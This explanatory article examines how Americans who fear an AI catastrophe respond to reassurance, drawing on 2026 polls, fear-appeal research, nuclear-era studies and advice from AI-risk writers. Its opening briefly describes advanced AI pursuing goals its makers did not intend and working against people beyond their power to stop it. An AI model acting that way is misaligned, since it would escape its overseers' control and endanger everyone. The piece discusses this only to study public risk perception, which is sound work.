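# How people who fear advanced AI respond to reassurance, and which arguments for good outcomes persuade them

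## Who fears advanced AI and how that fear is measured

Fear of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is the worry that machines able to outdo people at most mental work will do great harm. The worst outcome people fear is an AI catastrophe, in which advanced AI causes human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. The usual argument for expecting one begins with companies' efforts to build systems more capable than any person. Nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend, and a system that was more capable than its makers and worked against them might be impossible to stop. Other people think a catastrophe is unlikely because they expect engineers and regulators to keep AI under human control.

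For a long time, mainly specialists argued about whether to fear advanced AI. By the autumn of 2026, that fear had become common among the American public. Many people are troubled by a danger that hardly any of them can do anything about, and friends, scientists and company heads offer them reassurance, which here means any message meant to reduce fear, whether or not it gives reasons. Whether reassurance works depends on what it is supposed to change, and the polls are less clear on this than their headlines suggest. Nearly all of them also survey the general public without singling out the worried audience, the people who already think an AI catastrophe is a serious possibility and are troubled by it.

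### Belief, worry, anxiety and priority

Polls on AI tend not to distinguish between belief, worry, anxiety and priority. Belief is how likely a person thinks a catastrophe is. Worry is how much the thought troubles them when it comes up. Anxiety persists between those moments, as poor sleep, racing thoughts, or preoccupation with the subject or avoidance of it. Priority is how the danger ranks against other demands on a person's time, money and vote.

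Dana, a hypothetical schoolteacher, has read a fair amount about AI and puts the chance of catastrophe at 15%. She talks about it with some feeling at dinner when it is in the news, but she sleeps well. If a pollster asks what the government should work on, she names health costs and schools, but not AI. After she has a daughter, her estimate is still 15%, but she lies awake at night and has stopped reading the news. A pollster who asked only for her probability would record no change. Therapy might help her sleep without changing her estimate, while a persuasive article might lower the estimate to 5% without helping her sleep.

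Belief is the only one of the four with a natural unit, the probability a person gives to an AI catastrophe. People who follow the debate call it p(doom). Two people can compare their numbers, which they can't do with "fairly concerned". But a number means little unless the event is specified. Suppose Dana's neighbour thinks there is a 50% chance that anyone builds superhuman AI this century, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if they do. His p(doom) for the century is 10% (0.5 × 0.2) if the question is about what will happen, and 20% if the question assumes that such AI is built. The figure will also be lower for extinction alone than for extinction or loss of control, and lower with a deadline of 2050 than with no deadline. The answer also depends on the format in which a researcher asks for it. And a probability doesn't measure how the person feels, since 10% may comfort one person and horrify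 another.

Two polls from autumn 2026 show how much the measured level of fear depends on the question. For *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked American adults, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, for a headline figure of 73%. Two weeks later, Ipsos asked about risks from the growth of AI, and 33% rated human extinction a "high risk", according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). Far more gave that rating to the hacking of secure computer systems (73%) or the loss of many jobs (65%).

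Quinnipiac's figure of three quarters of Americans and Ipsos's figure of one third are compatible, because Quinnipiac measured worry and Ipsos came closer to measuring belief. A person can be "somewhat concerned" about extinction while thinking it improbable. In the POLITICO poll of September 2026, about two thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. That share falls between the other two, as expected, since "moderate" is a lower bar than "high". None of these pollsters asked about sleep or dread, so the figures don't show how many Americans are suffering.

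### Five surveys and the middle answer

Most polling on AI concerns the technology in general rather than catastrophe. Roser (2026) compared five such surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, written for the website Our World in Data. He included only surveys that drew their participants at random, because anyone can sign up for an opt-in panel and the results can be very inaccurate. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% on a randomly recruited panel.

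The survey questions are worded quite differently. Pew Research Center (2026) asked how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made people feel: more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In the survey behind Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), respondents chose between more harm than good, more good than harm, and equal amounts. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents judged whether over the next ten years "the impact of artificial intelligence (AI) on the U.S. will be" positive, negative or equal. Quinnipiac asked about harm and good in people's day-to-day lives, and Ipsos asked whether AI is good or bad for society. Neither offered a middle answer. The table gives percentages and uses Quinnipiac's September reading, whereas Roser used the March reading of 55 to 34.

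| Survey, 2026 | Negative | Middle | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | 52 | 37 | 9 |
| Gallup, May | 39 | 52 | 9 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 39 | 35 | 18 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | 53 | none | 34 |
| ABC News, October | 57 | none | 42 |

In every one of these polls, more people gave a negative answer than a positive one, which is Roser's point, but the margin was nearly six to one at Pew and well under two to one at Quinnipiac. Gallup and Quinnipiac are the most useful to compare because both asked people to weigh harm against good, but only Gallup offered a middle answer, which 52% chose. In Quinnipiac's poll, the negative share was 14 percentage points higher, the positive share was 25 points higher, and 13% gave no opinion, which together add up to that 52%. If the middle answer explained the whole difference, the people who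 choose it would lean towards "good" when they had to pick a side. It probably doesn't, because Quinnipiac asked about daily life, and people rate AI more positively there than for society: in the Ipsos survey, 50% called AI good for themselves and 42% called it good for society. To isolate the effect of the middle answer, a pollster would have to offer it to only a random half of the sample.

In Pew's surveys, which have the longest trend, the share of people more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022. It rose to 52% by August 2023, after ChatGPT had made chatbots widely familiar, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Individual views are less stable than those later figures suggest. Annenberg questioned 1,241 people twice, about four months apart, and their two answers on AI's impact correlated at 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept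 their place relative to everyone else. The average barely moved. Many people's answers shift a little in each direction without anyone trying to persuade them, so anyone who claims to have changed minds has to show a larger change than that.

### What the rankings rank

In October 2026, headlines reported that AI had entered the top ten American fears in the yearly survey by Chapman University in California. Tangermann (2026), in *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI*, wrote that AI now frightened people more than a loved one's terminal diagnosis. According to カラパイア's *アメリカ人が恐れるものトップ10、AIへの不安が初めてランクイン* (2026), a Japanese report on the survey, 51.9% of the 1,221 adults questioned in April feared AI's harm to politics, which ranked third. The serious illness of a loved one ranked fourth, at 51.8%. The gap of 0.1 percentage points is about one respondent, and it is much smaller than the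 3.6-point margin of error for the 2025 survey of 1,015 people.

The rise in rank is also less than it seems. Ashley Wendell Kranjac, a sociologist at Chapman, warned that the top ten "doesn't tell the full story". In 2025, Chapman asked people "How afraid are you of the following?" and offered four answers from "not afraid" to "very afraid" (Rapoport, Kline and Enterline, *Survey of American Fears Methods Report*, 2025). The only item on AI was about AI replacing people at work, which 49.2% feared (Chapman University, *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11*, 2025). The items on AI harming politics and the economy, which came third and seventh in 2026, were not on the 2025 form, so they could not have ranked that year. Other fears also fell. In 2025, 58.9% feared the illness of a loved one, and a fear shared by 51.9% would have come thirteenth (Chapman University, *The Chapman Survey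 of American Fears Wave 11 High to Low*, 2025).

People in the Chapman survey rated each fear separately, and Chapman then sorted the fears by their totals, so a person who is "very afraid" of thirty things counts towards all thirty. The resulting order shows how widespread each fear is. To learn which fears matter most to people, researchers need to ask them to choose between fears.

The same applies to the study by Travis M. in *Study Report*, published by the website Clearer Thinking, though it included a concern much closer to catastrophe. In October 2025, 403 Americans from an online recruitment platform rated 16 possible concerns about AI from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). One was superintelligence, defined as AI that "drastically surpasses human cognitive abilities across all domains" and gains the power to shape civilisation, perhaps harmfully. It ranked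 thirteenth, while misinformation ranked first, followed by scams and then authoritarian control. Its exact rank is uncertain because neighbouring items overlap statistically, but the top three were rated clearly higher. The average rating for superintelligence was still above 2, "somewhat concerned".

The study also found that concerns about AI tend to occur together. Someone troubled by superintelligence is usually troubled by deepfakes and job losses as well, so an argument that addresses only extinction leaves their other concerns unanswered. Among respondents, 43% were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, while only 2.4% were more concerned about the effects on themselves.

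### Who is more afraid, and what that proves

Opinion of AI has worsened fastest among young adults. Gallup found that the share of Americans aged 18 to 29 who see more harm than good in AI rose from 36% to 47% in a year. Politics may be starting to matter too. Travis M. found no link between political views and overall concern in October 2025, but YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious". In the Ipsos survey, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. Views also differ by how much people use AI. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of those who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. These figures don't show whether using AI reduces concern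 or whether less concerned people are more likely to use it. David Brancaccio, discussing a similar gap in the Chapman data in Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026), said he couldn't tell either.

Guingrich and Graziano, in *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, surveyed 402 US residents. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* that they recruited participants through the online platform Prolific in June 2023. Participants responded to statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world" and filled in questionnaires on personality, loneliness and social life. Most disagreed with the doom statements. Those who scored higher on neuroticism (a tendency towards negative emotions such as worry) or on loneliness were more pessimistic about AI's large-scale impact. People with better social health (social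 competence, sociability and self-esteem), agreeable people and those at ease with technology were more optimistic.

The study doesn't support the conclusion that fear of AI is a symptom. It uses "p(doom)" to mean a set of attitudes rather than a probability. The sample statement begins with "I worry", and people prone to worry are more likely to agree with any statement that begins that way, so the questionnaire itself may account for part of the correlation. Cause could also run in the other direction, if dread of AI cuts a person off from friends who don't share it. Or something else, such as losing a job to software, could cause both.

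Even if neuroticism does make people fear AI, that would not show the fear is irrational, because nervous people may also be more likely to notice a real danger. The same inference would discredit optimists too, since being sociable and fond of gadgets is no evidence that AI will turn out well. To show that the fear is irrational, researchers would have to compare frightened people's beliefs with the evidence about AI, or find that they ignore evidence that ought to change their minds. Guingrich and Graziano did neither. Most of their participants rejected the doom statements, so their results describe a mostly unworried public in 2023.

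### How experiments test a message

Researchers use experiments to test whether a message changes people's views, and Clearer Thinking's study included a small one. Participants were randomly assigned to read either a one-sentence definition of each concern (the control group, 200 people) or the definition plus a longer description with examples (203 people). Random assignment makes the groups alike, apart from chance differences, in age, temperament and everything else, including traits nobody measured. Any difference in their answers larger than chance would produce must therefore come from the text. Average concern was 0.14 points higher on the 0-to-4 scale among those who read the longer descriptions, a difference too small to distinguish from zero, perhaps because most participants already had settled views.

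A before-and-after design asks the same people the same question before and after the message. Clearer Thinking also did this, asking about general concern at the start and again at the end. The design picks up small changes because it compares each person with themselves, but without a control group, researchers can't tell whether the message or repeating the question caused a change.

Sizes need care. When Gallup's share of people who see more harm than good went from 31% to 39%, it rose by 8 percentage points, which is also a rise of about 26%. A message that takes someone's p(doom) from 10% to 8% has lowered it by 2 points or by a fifth, and its author will be tempted to mention the fifth. To compare studies that use different scales, researchers calculate a standardised effect size, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread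 of individual answers:

d = (average with the message − average without it) / standard deviation

By convention, a Cohen's d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the standard deviation in the Clearer Thinking experiment were 1 point, the 0.14-point difference in concern between readers of the long and short descriptions would be a d of 0.14. A random reader of the long descriptions would then be more concerned than a random reader of the short ones about 54 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect.

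The hardest problem for research on reassurance is the demand effect, in which people change their answers because they guess what the researcher wants. Someone who says they fear AI, reads a page on why it will probably go well, and is then asked again how afraid they are can tell what the page was for. A lower rating may then reflect relief or politeness. Random assignment doesn't solve this if the control group reads about gardening, because that text doesn't reveal what the researchers hope to find. Researchers can disguise the purpose of the study or ask again weeks later, when the wish to please them has faded. They can also give the control group a message with the same obvious aim but weaker arguments, so that both groups feel the same pressure to say they are reassured.

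## What fear does when there is no clear way to act on it

Public warnings usually come with instructions. Doctors who warn about skin cancer, for example, recommend sunscreen. People who warn about an AI catastrophe often have no comparable advice. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence pursue the goals its makers intend, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Psychologists have studied for decades how people respond to frightening messages, though mostly messages about smoking, disease and nuclear war.

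### Judging the threat, then the remedy

The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992) to explain why fear appeals work in some cases and fail in others. A fear appeal describes a danger so that people will follow a recommendation. In the model, a person who receives a fear appeal makes two judgements in turn.

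People first judge a threat's severity (how bad the harm would be) and their susceptibility to it (how likely it is to happen to them). If they find the threat trivial or irrelevant, they stop there and do nothing. Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, gives the example of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses and can cause lung cancer. In 1988, American officials urged 80 million households to test for it. The tests were simple and cheap, but few people responded, because they tended to assume their own homes had less radon than average.

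People who feel threatened then judge whether the recommended action works (response efficacy) and whether they can carry it out (self-efficacy). If the message addresses neither, they rely on past experience and existing beliefs.

When efficacy outweighs the threat, people make plans and act to reduce the danger, which is called danger control. If the threat outweighs efficacy, they turn to fear control and try to reduce the fear instead, by avoiding the subject, playing the danger down, or deciding that whoever warned them is manipulating them. In both cases, the size of the threat determines how strongly they respond.

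Witte calls the level of threat at which people switch to fear control the critical point. People with high efficacy never reach it, so a more frightening message makes them do more about the danger. People with low efficacy reach it at once. People with moderate efficacy do more as the danger seems to grow, until it suddenly looks insurmountable and they give up.

Dana, the schoolteacher who gives a 15% chance of catastrophe, has a brother, Marc, who gives the same estimate. They watch the same interview with a frightened AI researcher. Marc once helped his neighbours stop a chemical plant, so he believes that politicians respond to organised pressure and that he knows how to apply it. He writes to his senator and joins a campaign. Dana thinks any law will come too late and that no company cares what a teacher thinks. She switches the interview off and avoids the news for a week.

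If a second warning raises both their estimates to 30%, Marc campaigns harder and Dana avoids the subject more. But if Marc's confidence in politicians was only moderate, the second warning may push him past the critical point, so that he quits even though nothing about politicians has changed. Anyone who wants to help Dana could try to lower her estimate or show her an action that works. Either might calm her, but on Witte's model only showing her an action that works would make her more likely to act.

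People who live near a real danger do ask what would protect them. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986, European officials assured the public that reactors in their own countries were safe. Witte cites a poll of people living near two French nuclear sites. Only 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened, and 43% wanted information on preventing accidents and on the effects of radioactivity.

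A weakness of the model is that threat and efficacy have no common unit. Witte writes that people compare them subjectively, so a researcher who sees someone act can always conclude afterwards that efficacy must have been the greater of the two. To test the model, researchers have to vary threat and efficacy themselves and then see what people do.

### Does fear without a remedy backfire?

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), a meta-analysis, pooled the results of 127 articles about fear appeals, covering 248 samples and 27,372 people. In each experiment, one group received a frightening message and a comparison group received a milder one or none. The frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards the recommendation by a d of 0.29 on average. This means that a random person from the group that received the frightening message was more persuaded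 than a random person from the comparison group about 58 times in 100.

Messages that included a statement about efficacy had about twice the effect (d = 0.43) of messages that didn't (d = 0.21), which fits Witte's model. But Tannenbaum and colleagues found no sign of the model's other implication, that a frightening message without any efficacy should push people away from the recommendation. The average effect was positive even without an efficacy statement. In 21 samples that allowed a comparison of moderately and highly frightening messages, the difference in effect was close to zero, though the estimate was imprecise.

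This is weaker evidence about AI than it looks, because leaving efficacy out of a message doesn't make people feel helpless. Someone who reads a frightening leaflet about tetanus already knows that vaccines exist. To make people feel helpless, researchers would have to tell them that nothing works, which they seldom do, probably because it seems unethical. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) pooled 158 comparisons, many of them from the same studies, and separated messages that cast doubt on efficacy from messages that left it out. Only eight involved messages that cast doubt on both the remedy and the audience's ability to use it. Their results leaned in the direction Witte predicted but were too uncertain to distinguish from chance. So researchers have hardly tested the kind of message that Hubinger's post most resembles.

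Bigsby and Albarracín also found that fear appeals were more effective when they included information that the remedy works (response efficacy), but adding information that people are able to use it (self-efficacy) made no detectable difference. The clearest evidence comes from 19 comparisons in which researchers varied the efficacy information within a single experiment and kept the message frightening. Adding the information substantially raised intentions and behaviour (d = 0.79). Response efficacy alone did about as well (d = 0.73) as both kinds together (d = 0.81), though each estimate comes from few studies and almost nobody has tested self-efficacy on its own.

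Most of these experiments concerned health, and more than half of the samples in the 2015 meta-analysis consisted of university students. None is direct evidence about people who already lose sleep over AI. Environmental dangers are a closer match than illness, since one person can't remove them. For those dangers, Bigsby and Albarracín found an effect of only 0.06, compared with 0.55 for cancer. Tannenbaum and colleagues had reported 0.24 for environmental and social topics, but they counted attitudes as well as intentions and behaviour, and attitudes are easier to change. Behaviour is hard to change even when the remedy is a single injection. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found only one study that had measured what people did. In that study, the frightening version of a flipchart about tetanus led to no more vaccinations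 than the plain one.

### Why the remedy for AI seems out of reach

Someone who fears skin cancer can wear sunscreen, but no one can protect themselves from an AI catastrophe on their own. A few companies build the systems and a few governments could restrict them, so any remedy has to be collective.

The campaign group PauseAI, for example, wants the heads of AI companies to publicly support a pause in development, as a first step towards binding international regulation. A supporter who expects this to prevent a catastrophe has to believe that the campaign will grow large enough for executives to listen, that they will agree, that rival governments will sign and enforce a treaty, and that researchers will use the extra time to make AI safe. If she gives each step an even chance, assuming the previous one succeeds, the plan has about a 6% chance of working (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). Her own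 contribution to the first step is tiny. The public is also divided on a pause. SmarterArticles reports that in the POLITICO poll of September 2026, 48% favoured one and 31% wanted development to continue.

Almost anyone can sign a petition or write to a legislator, so the main obstacle is low response efficacy (doubt that the action works) rather than low self-efficacy (doubt that one can do it). If Bigsby and Albarracín's results carry over from health, campaigners who stress how little time a letter takes will achieve little unless people also believe that letters work.

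Collective efficacy, the belief that enough people can act together, matters much more for AI risk than for sunscreen use, but Witte's model does not include it as a separate factor. Witte lists angry protests by people who live next to a nuclear reactor as a fear-control response, alongside denial. That classification seems wrong for a danger that only governments and companies can remove, because protest may be the most direct form of danger control that ordinary people have.

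### Majority concern and small marches

On February 28, 2026, PauseAI and other groups marched through London from the offices of OpenAI to those of Google and Meta. The organisers counted more than 300 people and called it the largest protest ever specifically about AI (PauseAI, 2026). Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* also put the peak at about 300, and reported that Pull the Plug, another organiser, gave a figure of 500 for the whole day. In a YouGov survey four months earlier, 53% of Americans said AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity.

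Hubinger's warning and the resignation of another researcher, Jacob Coxon, made the danger headline news in September. About a week later, roughly two dozen people protested outside a technology conference in San Francisco (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). Turnout grew in the autumn. PauseAI drew around 1,000 people to a rally on November 21, and hundreds joined a London march by Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug on December 5 (Mills, 2026, *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*). The December marchers also objected to new data centres, so the turnout there overstates how many people came out of fear of extinction.

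The polls and the marches do differ, but writers tend to overstate the contrast. They compare American survey answers with British marchers, and they treat marching as the normal result of concern, when most people do little in politics beyond voting. SmarterArticles adds that AI was not among the 16 national worries Americans rated for Gallup in March 2026, but Gallup wrote that list, so AI's absence is not evidence of how much people worry about it.

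### Why so few people act

Insincere survey answers could explain part of the gap. A person can easily tick "somewhat likely" without having thought about extinction before or expecting to think about it again. But people can also sincerely believe in a danger and not act on it, as happened with nuclear war.

In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986), the social psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed more than 50 studies from the four decades after Hiroshima. She found that Americans imagined nuclear war as total destruction, and about 70% rated their own chances of surviving one as poor. In a Pittsburgh survey, people on average put the chance of such a war in their lifetimes at one in three. Yet most people seldom worried about it, and though 77% supported a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons, most wrote no letters, signed no petitions and joined no organisations.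 Fiske discussed the same mismatch in *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* (1987). The survey answers had stayed much the same for decades and across social groups, which suggests that people weren't making them up on the spot.

Fiske's explanation begins with salience, or how often a subject comes to mind. Most people weren't thinking about nuclear war. In November 1983, *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack and its aftermath, changed that for a few weeks. People came to picture nuclear war as bleaker, and some called antinuclear groups, mostly for information. Multiple studies found no change in their views on arms control or in their sense that they could influence it, and Congress received no flood of letters. So a burst of attention can make people more frightened without giving them anything to do. The warnings of September 2026 may have had a similar effect, but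 no comparable body of studies exists yet.

The risk of extinction from AI may be even less salient than nuclear war was. In *Why Doesn’t the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, Wiggins (2026) asks readers to imagine a cheap new form of nuclear power with a 10% chance of killing everyone within 50 years, and supposes that most people would refuse it. He thinks people react more mildly to AI because of the affect heuristic, the habit of judging a risk by the feelings it provokes. People have seen photographs of Hiroshima, but nothing comparable for an AI catastrophe.

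Avoidance is the explanation closest to Witte's model. In the nuclear debate, *Scared stiff* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1986) argued that activists' frightening tactics had numbed many people. Fiske was sceptical. She warned that alarmed researchers easily assume everyone else must be alarmed too and suppressing it. Therapists did report deep nuclear dread, but their patients were not typical of the public. The dispute is hard to settle with a survey, because people who avoid the subject and people who never think about it will both report little worry. Offering both groups a remedy they believe in could help tell them apart, because the avoiders' concern should return while the others' should change little.

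The last explanation is that people have judged, perhaps correctly, that acting is futile. Fiske argued that staying calm and inactive is not irrational if one's activism would make no difference, and she thought nobody knew whether it would. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a movement of a million people would raise the chance of an AI treaty by 10 percentage points, and that a treaty would halve a 15% risk of extinction. The movement would lower the risk by 0.75 percentage points (0.10 × 7.5), and each member's average share would be less than one hundred-millionth. Someone who cares only about her own survival would gain more from checking her smoke alarm. But extinction would kill about eight billion people, so the same share amounts to 60 expected lives saved. A selfish person can therefore reasonably stay at home even if she accepts the same numbers that would lead an altruistic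 person to march.

Most of the general public seem not to act mainly because they rarely think about AI or doubt that acting would help. Avoidance also contributes, but less. People who are worried about AI already have it on their minds, so lack of attention can't explain their inaction, and either avoidance or a sense of futility must explain more of it.

Fiske's comparison of activists with other Americans supports this. Antinuclear activists held only somewhat stronger views than the rest of the public. They differed more in how often they thought about nuclear war (several minutes a day) and in their belief that citizens acting together could prevent it. They also had friends and family who approved of their activism. These are correlations, and the activists' confidence may have come from their activism as well as led to it. In some studies activists reported more worry and anger than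 other people, though less hopelessness, so their confidence didn't bring calm. Mass protest was also possible without a confident public. In June 1982, roughly a million people rallied in New York against nuclear weapons while the typical American did nothing.

A few people who fear AI have become activists. Benjamin Schmidt gave up a doctorate in bioinformatics to campaign full time, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *Warum die Sorge vor KI nur wenige Menschen auf die Straße treibt* (2026). *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026) is a blogger's account of the London march in February. The blogger believes that everyone will die if companies build superintelligence, but had never attended a protest before.

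Others prepare to survive. Fiske found that nuclear survivalists, who built shelters and stored food, thought a war was likely and nobody could prevent it, but reported little worry because they expected to survive it. In September 2026, Coxon told the BBC that some people who build AI had looked at rural property.

### People who expect the end of the world

The nuclear studies are old and concern a danger with a different history. Newer research examines how people respond when they expect the world to end for any reason. For *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive* (2026), Billet, White and colleagues developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 people, then gave it to 1,409 Americans from several Christian groups, Jews, Muslims and people without a religion. Nearly a third said the world would end within their lifetime. This is a reason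 to be cautious about polls on AI extinction, because some respondents may already expect an apocalypse and accept AI as one more possible cause.

Expecting the world to end did not generally mean giving up. The questionnaire covers how near people think the end is, whether humans or a divine power will cause it, whether they will welcome it, and how much control they feel they have over it. Particle.news' *Study Finds Apocalyptic Beliefs Widespread in North America* reports that those who thought the end was near and that humans would cause it saw global risks as more serious and were more willing to support sweeping action against them. These answers describe what people say they would support, which can be far from what they do, as the nuclear research shows.

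Perceived control is the part of this work most relevant to reassurance. Matthew Billet, the lead researcher, told the German broadcaster DW that people can tolerate threats that distress others if they believe that their own actions matter in the apocalypse and that a utopia will follow it. He described the two beliefs together, so it isn't clear how much of the comfort comes from each. Among antinuclear activists, who thought they could prevent the disaster, a sense of control was associated with writing to Congress, but among people who expect the disaster to end well, it may only make the danger easier to live with.

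## How worried people cope and what helps them

Someone who fears AI and can do little about it still has to live with the fear. In *Stress, Appraisal, and Coping* (1984), Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman distinguished problem-focused coping (trying to change the situation) from emotion-focused coping (trying to change how one feels about it). Folkman added meaning-focused coping in the 1990s, after studying men who cared for partners dying of AIDS. The men couldn't stop the disease and were often distressed, but many also had good moments because they valued the care they gave or enjoyed small everyday events.

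Dana, who lies awake worrying about AI, could cope in all three ways. Joining her brother Marc's campaign for an AI treaty would be problem-focused coping. Avoiding AI news after dinner and taking up running to help her sleep would be emotion-focused coping. She would be using meaning-focused coping if she decided that raising her daughter and teaching well are worth doing however long the world lasts.

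Problem-focused coping is close to what Witte calls danger control. Emotion-focused coping is broader than fear control, because it includes denial but also harmless things like exercise. It is also the natural choice for people who can't control the problem, as is true of most people who fear an AI catastrophe. So if Dana feels calmer, she isn't necessarily avoiding anything.

### What therapists reported in autumn 2026

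That autumn, therapists told reporters that AI was coming up more often in their sessions. Candice Thompson, who practises in Silicon Valley, told The New York Times that she had come to hear fears about AI regularly, including from clients outside the technology industry. She had "never seen an existential threat like this" in her career, according to *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026). Another therapist, Mark Wilkes, wrote of "techistential dread", by which he meant the dizziness of not knowing whether the next advance will help people or hurt them.

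These are clinical impressions. Thompson's clients live where the AI companies are, and they had all sought therapy. Reporters writing about AI anxiety also look for therapists who see a lot of it. Coleman expects the number of such clients to rise "exponentially", but neither therapist gives a count that could support a forecast.

KIRO 7's *Survey* (2026) reported that one in four Americans are anxious about AI. The figure comes from Thriveworks, which sells therapy and benefits if people think of their worry as something to treat. "Anxious about AI" covers both people who expect to lose a job and people who expect to die. Thriveworks' therapists recommend keeping a journal, challenging negative thoughts and focusing on human experiences, which are all forms of emotion-focused coping.

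Advice that suits one fear may not suit another. In Scientific American's *‘AI Anxiety’ Is on the Rise* (2023), the psychologist Mary Alvord said her clients worried about privacy, jobs, students cheating and humans becoming obsolete. Jerri Lynn Hogg, a media psychologist, suggested trying the tools and learning their limits. That could help an illustrator who imagines that software can already do everything she does. But it could easily make things worse for someone who fears that AI is becoming too capable, especially since the systems have improved so much since 2023.

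### Living with a high p(doom)

The people with the most practice at living with this fear belong to an online community that formed around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for two decades. Many members think catastrophe is likely, and some have argued publicly about how to live with that belief. The community is small and unusual, and its members offer arguments and personal experience rather than trial results.

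On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky proposed that people who expected humanity to lose should aim to "die with dignity". Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, thought he was mostly serious despite the date, having heard him say much the same on other days. Yudkowsky asks readers to believe that humanity is very probably doomed, because making advanced AI safe is extremely hard and nobody has a plan that could plausibly work. He also asks them to keep trying to improve the odds while "mentally living in the world you think is reality", rather than adopt a hopeful scheme merely because the alternative is unbearable.

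His difficulty was motivation. If survival is almost impossible, doubling its probability still leaves it almost impossible. Yudkowsky therefore measures dignity by the log odds of survival. The odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction, and if the logarithm is to base 2, every doubling of the odds adds one point:

log odds = log₂(p / (1 − p))

On a log-odds scale, raising the chance of survival from one in a million to two in a million adds about one point, and so does raising it from one in three to one in two, though the gains in probability are one-millionth and one-sixth. The scale doesn't change which of two plans with known effects is better, because log odds rise whenever probability does. But it gives people who expect to fail a measure on which their work can make a visible difference.

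Yudkowsky doesn't try to lower anyone's p(doom), and he offers little comfort beyond an achievable goal. Ladish accepts his strategy, and his pessimism for the sake of argument, but finds the phrase "death with dignity" demotivating because it makes him think of terminally ill patients who have stopped fighting. He prefers an idea from the card game Magic: The Gathering. If a player who is badly behind only tries to limit the damage, she will lose slowly, so she should work out which cards could still win her the game (her "outs") and play as though she will draw one.

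In practice, this means looking for research or policies that might work and being ready to use them. Ladish wants people to stay hopeful while they "look the hard grim probabilities in the face", and says that imagining a wonderful future gets him up in the morning. Like Yudkowsky, he tries to change how people feel about their p(doom) without trying to lower it.

The card game also shows how this attitude could go wrong. Suppose a player has a 2% chance of drawing her winning card, and gambling on it means giving up her defence. She should gamble if she would otherwise certainly lose, but gambling is a bad mistake if careful play would win one game in ten. Unlike a player who knows her deck, nobody knows what all the outs are for AI, or whether the position is really so desperate. Ladish admits that his framing could tempt people to assume something convenient but unlikely. He answers that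 they must find a real out before playing to it, and that long odds don't excuse reckless or violent plans. He also allows that Yudkowsky's phrase may suit some people better. Researchers could easily test this by showing worried people one framing or the other at random and asking about their mood and plans a month later.

The most practical advice in the community is for people who don't work in AI research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023), thinks it very likely that advanced AI would wipe out everything of value if companies built it soon. He nevertheless says that "Normal Life is Worth Living", even for someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe very high, and tells readers to save for retirement, have children if they want them, and avoid debts they don't intend to repay.

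He argues partly from probability. If a man of 40 sees a 50% chance of catastrophe before he retires and stops saving, he will be old and poor in half of the futures he expects. Staff at the RAND Corporation, who planned American nuclear strategy, are said to have skipped their retirement contributions because they expected a war, and those who reached retirement had less to live on. Borrowing has the same problem. Someone with a loan due in 2033 avoids repaying it only if the world ends by then, and spends the years until then wondering whether it will.

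Zvi's other reasons are psychological. He thinks living as if there were no tomorrow is fun for a week, perhaps a month, and then feels empty. He also thinks people who haven't prepared for an ordinary future become more stressed as life goes on, and find it harder to admit their mistake because they have given up so much for it. He offers no data, but this fits his account of friends and acquaintances who made drastic choices because of predictions that didn't come true.

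Of these writers, Zvi comes closest to encouraging readers to revise their p(doom). He tells anyone who loses sleep over AI to form their own view of the evidence instead of adopting his or their friends', since frightened people can talk each other into a belief. Doing so might raise or lower their estimate. One of his reasons for thinking a normal life possible has weakened since he wrote, because he considered it plausible that AI would level off not far above the systems of 2023, and it didn't. His other reason, that regulation and other obstacles could slow AI's effects on daily life, doesn't depend on where AI levels off.

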